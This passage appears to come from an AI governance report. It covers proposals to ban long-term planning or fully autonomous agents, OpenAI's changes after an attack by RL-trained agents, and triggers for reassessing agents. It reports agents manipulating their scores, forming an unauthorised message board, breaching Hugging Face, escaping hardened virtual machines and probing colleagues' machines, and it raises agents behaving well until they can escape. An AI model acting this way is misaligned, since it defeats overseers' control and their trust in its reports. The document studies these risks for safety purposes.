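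### Proposals to restrict a combination directly

Two groups of researchers have proposed forbidding certain combinations of properties. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues address long-term planning agents in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024). These systems are designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. They include agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reward far into the future.

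The proposal builds on Cohen's argument that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would have a reason to seize control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues say that safety tests could not rule this out. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape human control is itself dangerous. If the test gives no such chance, a capable agent may notice and behave well until it gets one. They therefore want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to control the resources needed to build them. The ban would not apply to the answerer, which pursues no long-term goal, or to B, which is too weak.

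The July attack supports part of this argument, because agents trained by reinforcement learning went to great lengths to influence their scores. But they did so during a test and made little effort to hide it from people, so testing exposed the problem at that level of capability. Cohen and colleagues could reply that a more capable agent would have waited, and the attack is not evidence against that.

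The other proposal comes from Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, then at Hugging Face, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use, and then whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without preset constraints. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people rise with each level, and that developers should not build systems at the highest one.

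Their rule depends on autonomy, not skill, so it could cover B, which rewrites its own scripts. It could also cover a harmless agent that writes code in a sealed sandbox, depending on what counts as a constraint. Cohen and colleagues' rule has the opposite weakness, since it would miss a large group of mediocre agents.

#### Cost, definition and competition

Customers pay for agents largely because they can work for a long time without help, so either ban would remove much of their value. That loss would be easiest to justify if less restrictive limits failed. For a rough comparison, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That is a substantial expense, but much smaller than the loss from giving up long-running agents.

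Lawmakers would also have to define what they were banning. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles and found no settled definition of agentic AI. The only dedicated government framework they identify, which Singapore released in January 2026, also states that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent". A rule about long-term planning would need a measure of how far ahead a system plans. METR's time horizon would not work because it measures the difficulty of tasks. A developer could also split a banned agent into several permitted programs. Regulators could avoid some of these problems by restricting things they can check, such as whether an agent may run for more than a day or change its own code without approval.

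Concern about competition has changed company policy more than any other objection. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it clearly leads with a highly capable model but lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

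This is a reason to restrict the combination for all developers rather than leave it unrestricted. Cotra told Axios that the industry needs rules enforced "uniformly and fairly". Anthropic may be moving in this direction. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it plans to propose a policy framework on the speed of AI development, in addition to safeguards for particular models.

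### What OpenAI changed after the attack

OpenAI's most concrete changes restricted what its models could access. It first paused running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then decided case by case which work could resume. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation and forbids such work from reaching the internet, even indirectly. It is also isolating or replacing shared services like the one that carried the message board. In October it went further and ended live internet access during frontier training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

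OpenAI then set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. It is much better to find these flaws in a deliberate test than in an attack, but the flaws also support Cotra's warning about relying on isolation alone.

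OpenAI slowed its capability development but did not set a limit on how capable its models could become. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Two weeks later it rated Astra Critical and prepared to release it with stronger safeguards.

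OpenAI's plan includes no cap on how long agents may work, although its report links longer reasoning to joining the message board. OpenAI calls persistence "crucial for solving complex tasks", and has chosen to make long runs easier to interrupt. It is building tools to halt evaluations by type of agent or task. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this calculation after learning what the attack looked like.

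OpenAI found that models remembered instructions less reliably during long runs and changed its training in response, according to IT Brief New Zealand. When OpenAI replayed cases in which a long-running model had misbehaved, new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low severity. In one of these, the model, without good reason, explored other machines and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees.

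To limit feedback manipulation, OpenAI is training models to be more honest, penalising behaviour that exploits graders, and setting thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears during training. These changes address the motive behind the attack, but they are hard to check from outside, and a model can learn from penalties to hide its cheating. OpenAI also acknowledges that it is difficult to ensure every task has an honest solution at the scale of its training, so some agents will probably still face tasks they cannot solve honestly.

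The changes affect self-improvement mainly by adding checks between one model and the next. OpenAI is extending alignment tests to internal models that help train others, and filtering AI-generated training data that could pass on bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. None of this reduces the role of AI in building AI. In August, OpenAI wrote that it expects models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

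### When to assess again

Any limit applies to the system as it was when someone assessed it. Five kinds of change should prompt a new assessment, even if the model's name stays the same:

- **A new tool or credential.** The assessor should list again what the agent can reach, because a harmless tool may complete a dangerous combination with the ones it already has.
- **Longer runs.** A larger budget of time, steps or reasoning gives the agent more attempts and more chances to lose track of an instruction. Tests should last as long as the new runs.
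- **Added memory.** Notes can carry a task past a time limit or teach the agent unsafe habits. The assessor should repeat the safety tests after the agent has accumulated real entries.
- **Retraining.** Even training on harmless tasks can weaken a model's refusals, so the operator needs to repeat the tests of propensity as well as those of skill.
- **More copies.** If each agent has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board, 100 agents have about a 1% chance that at least one will do so. With 20,000 agents, the chance is about 86%.

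Company schedules cover only some of these events. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. This extra analysis depends on a judgement about the model, so giving the model a new password or a longer time limit need not trigger it. The EU code covers more of these events, since it asks developers to update their reports when further training, additional tools or more computing power at run time materially changes a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances.

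An operator who makes small changes every week cannot repeat every test each time. A short check of the affected property may be enough for one change, but the operator should compare the result with the last full assessment, not the previous week's version. Otherwise, a year of minor additions could turn a constrained assistant into something like system B without any change looking large enough to review.
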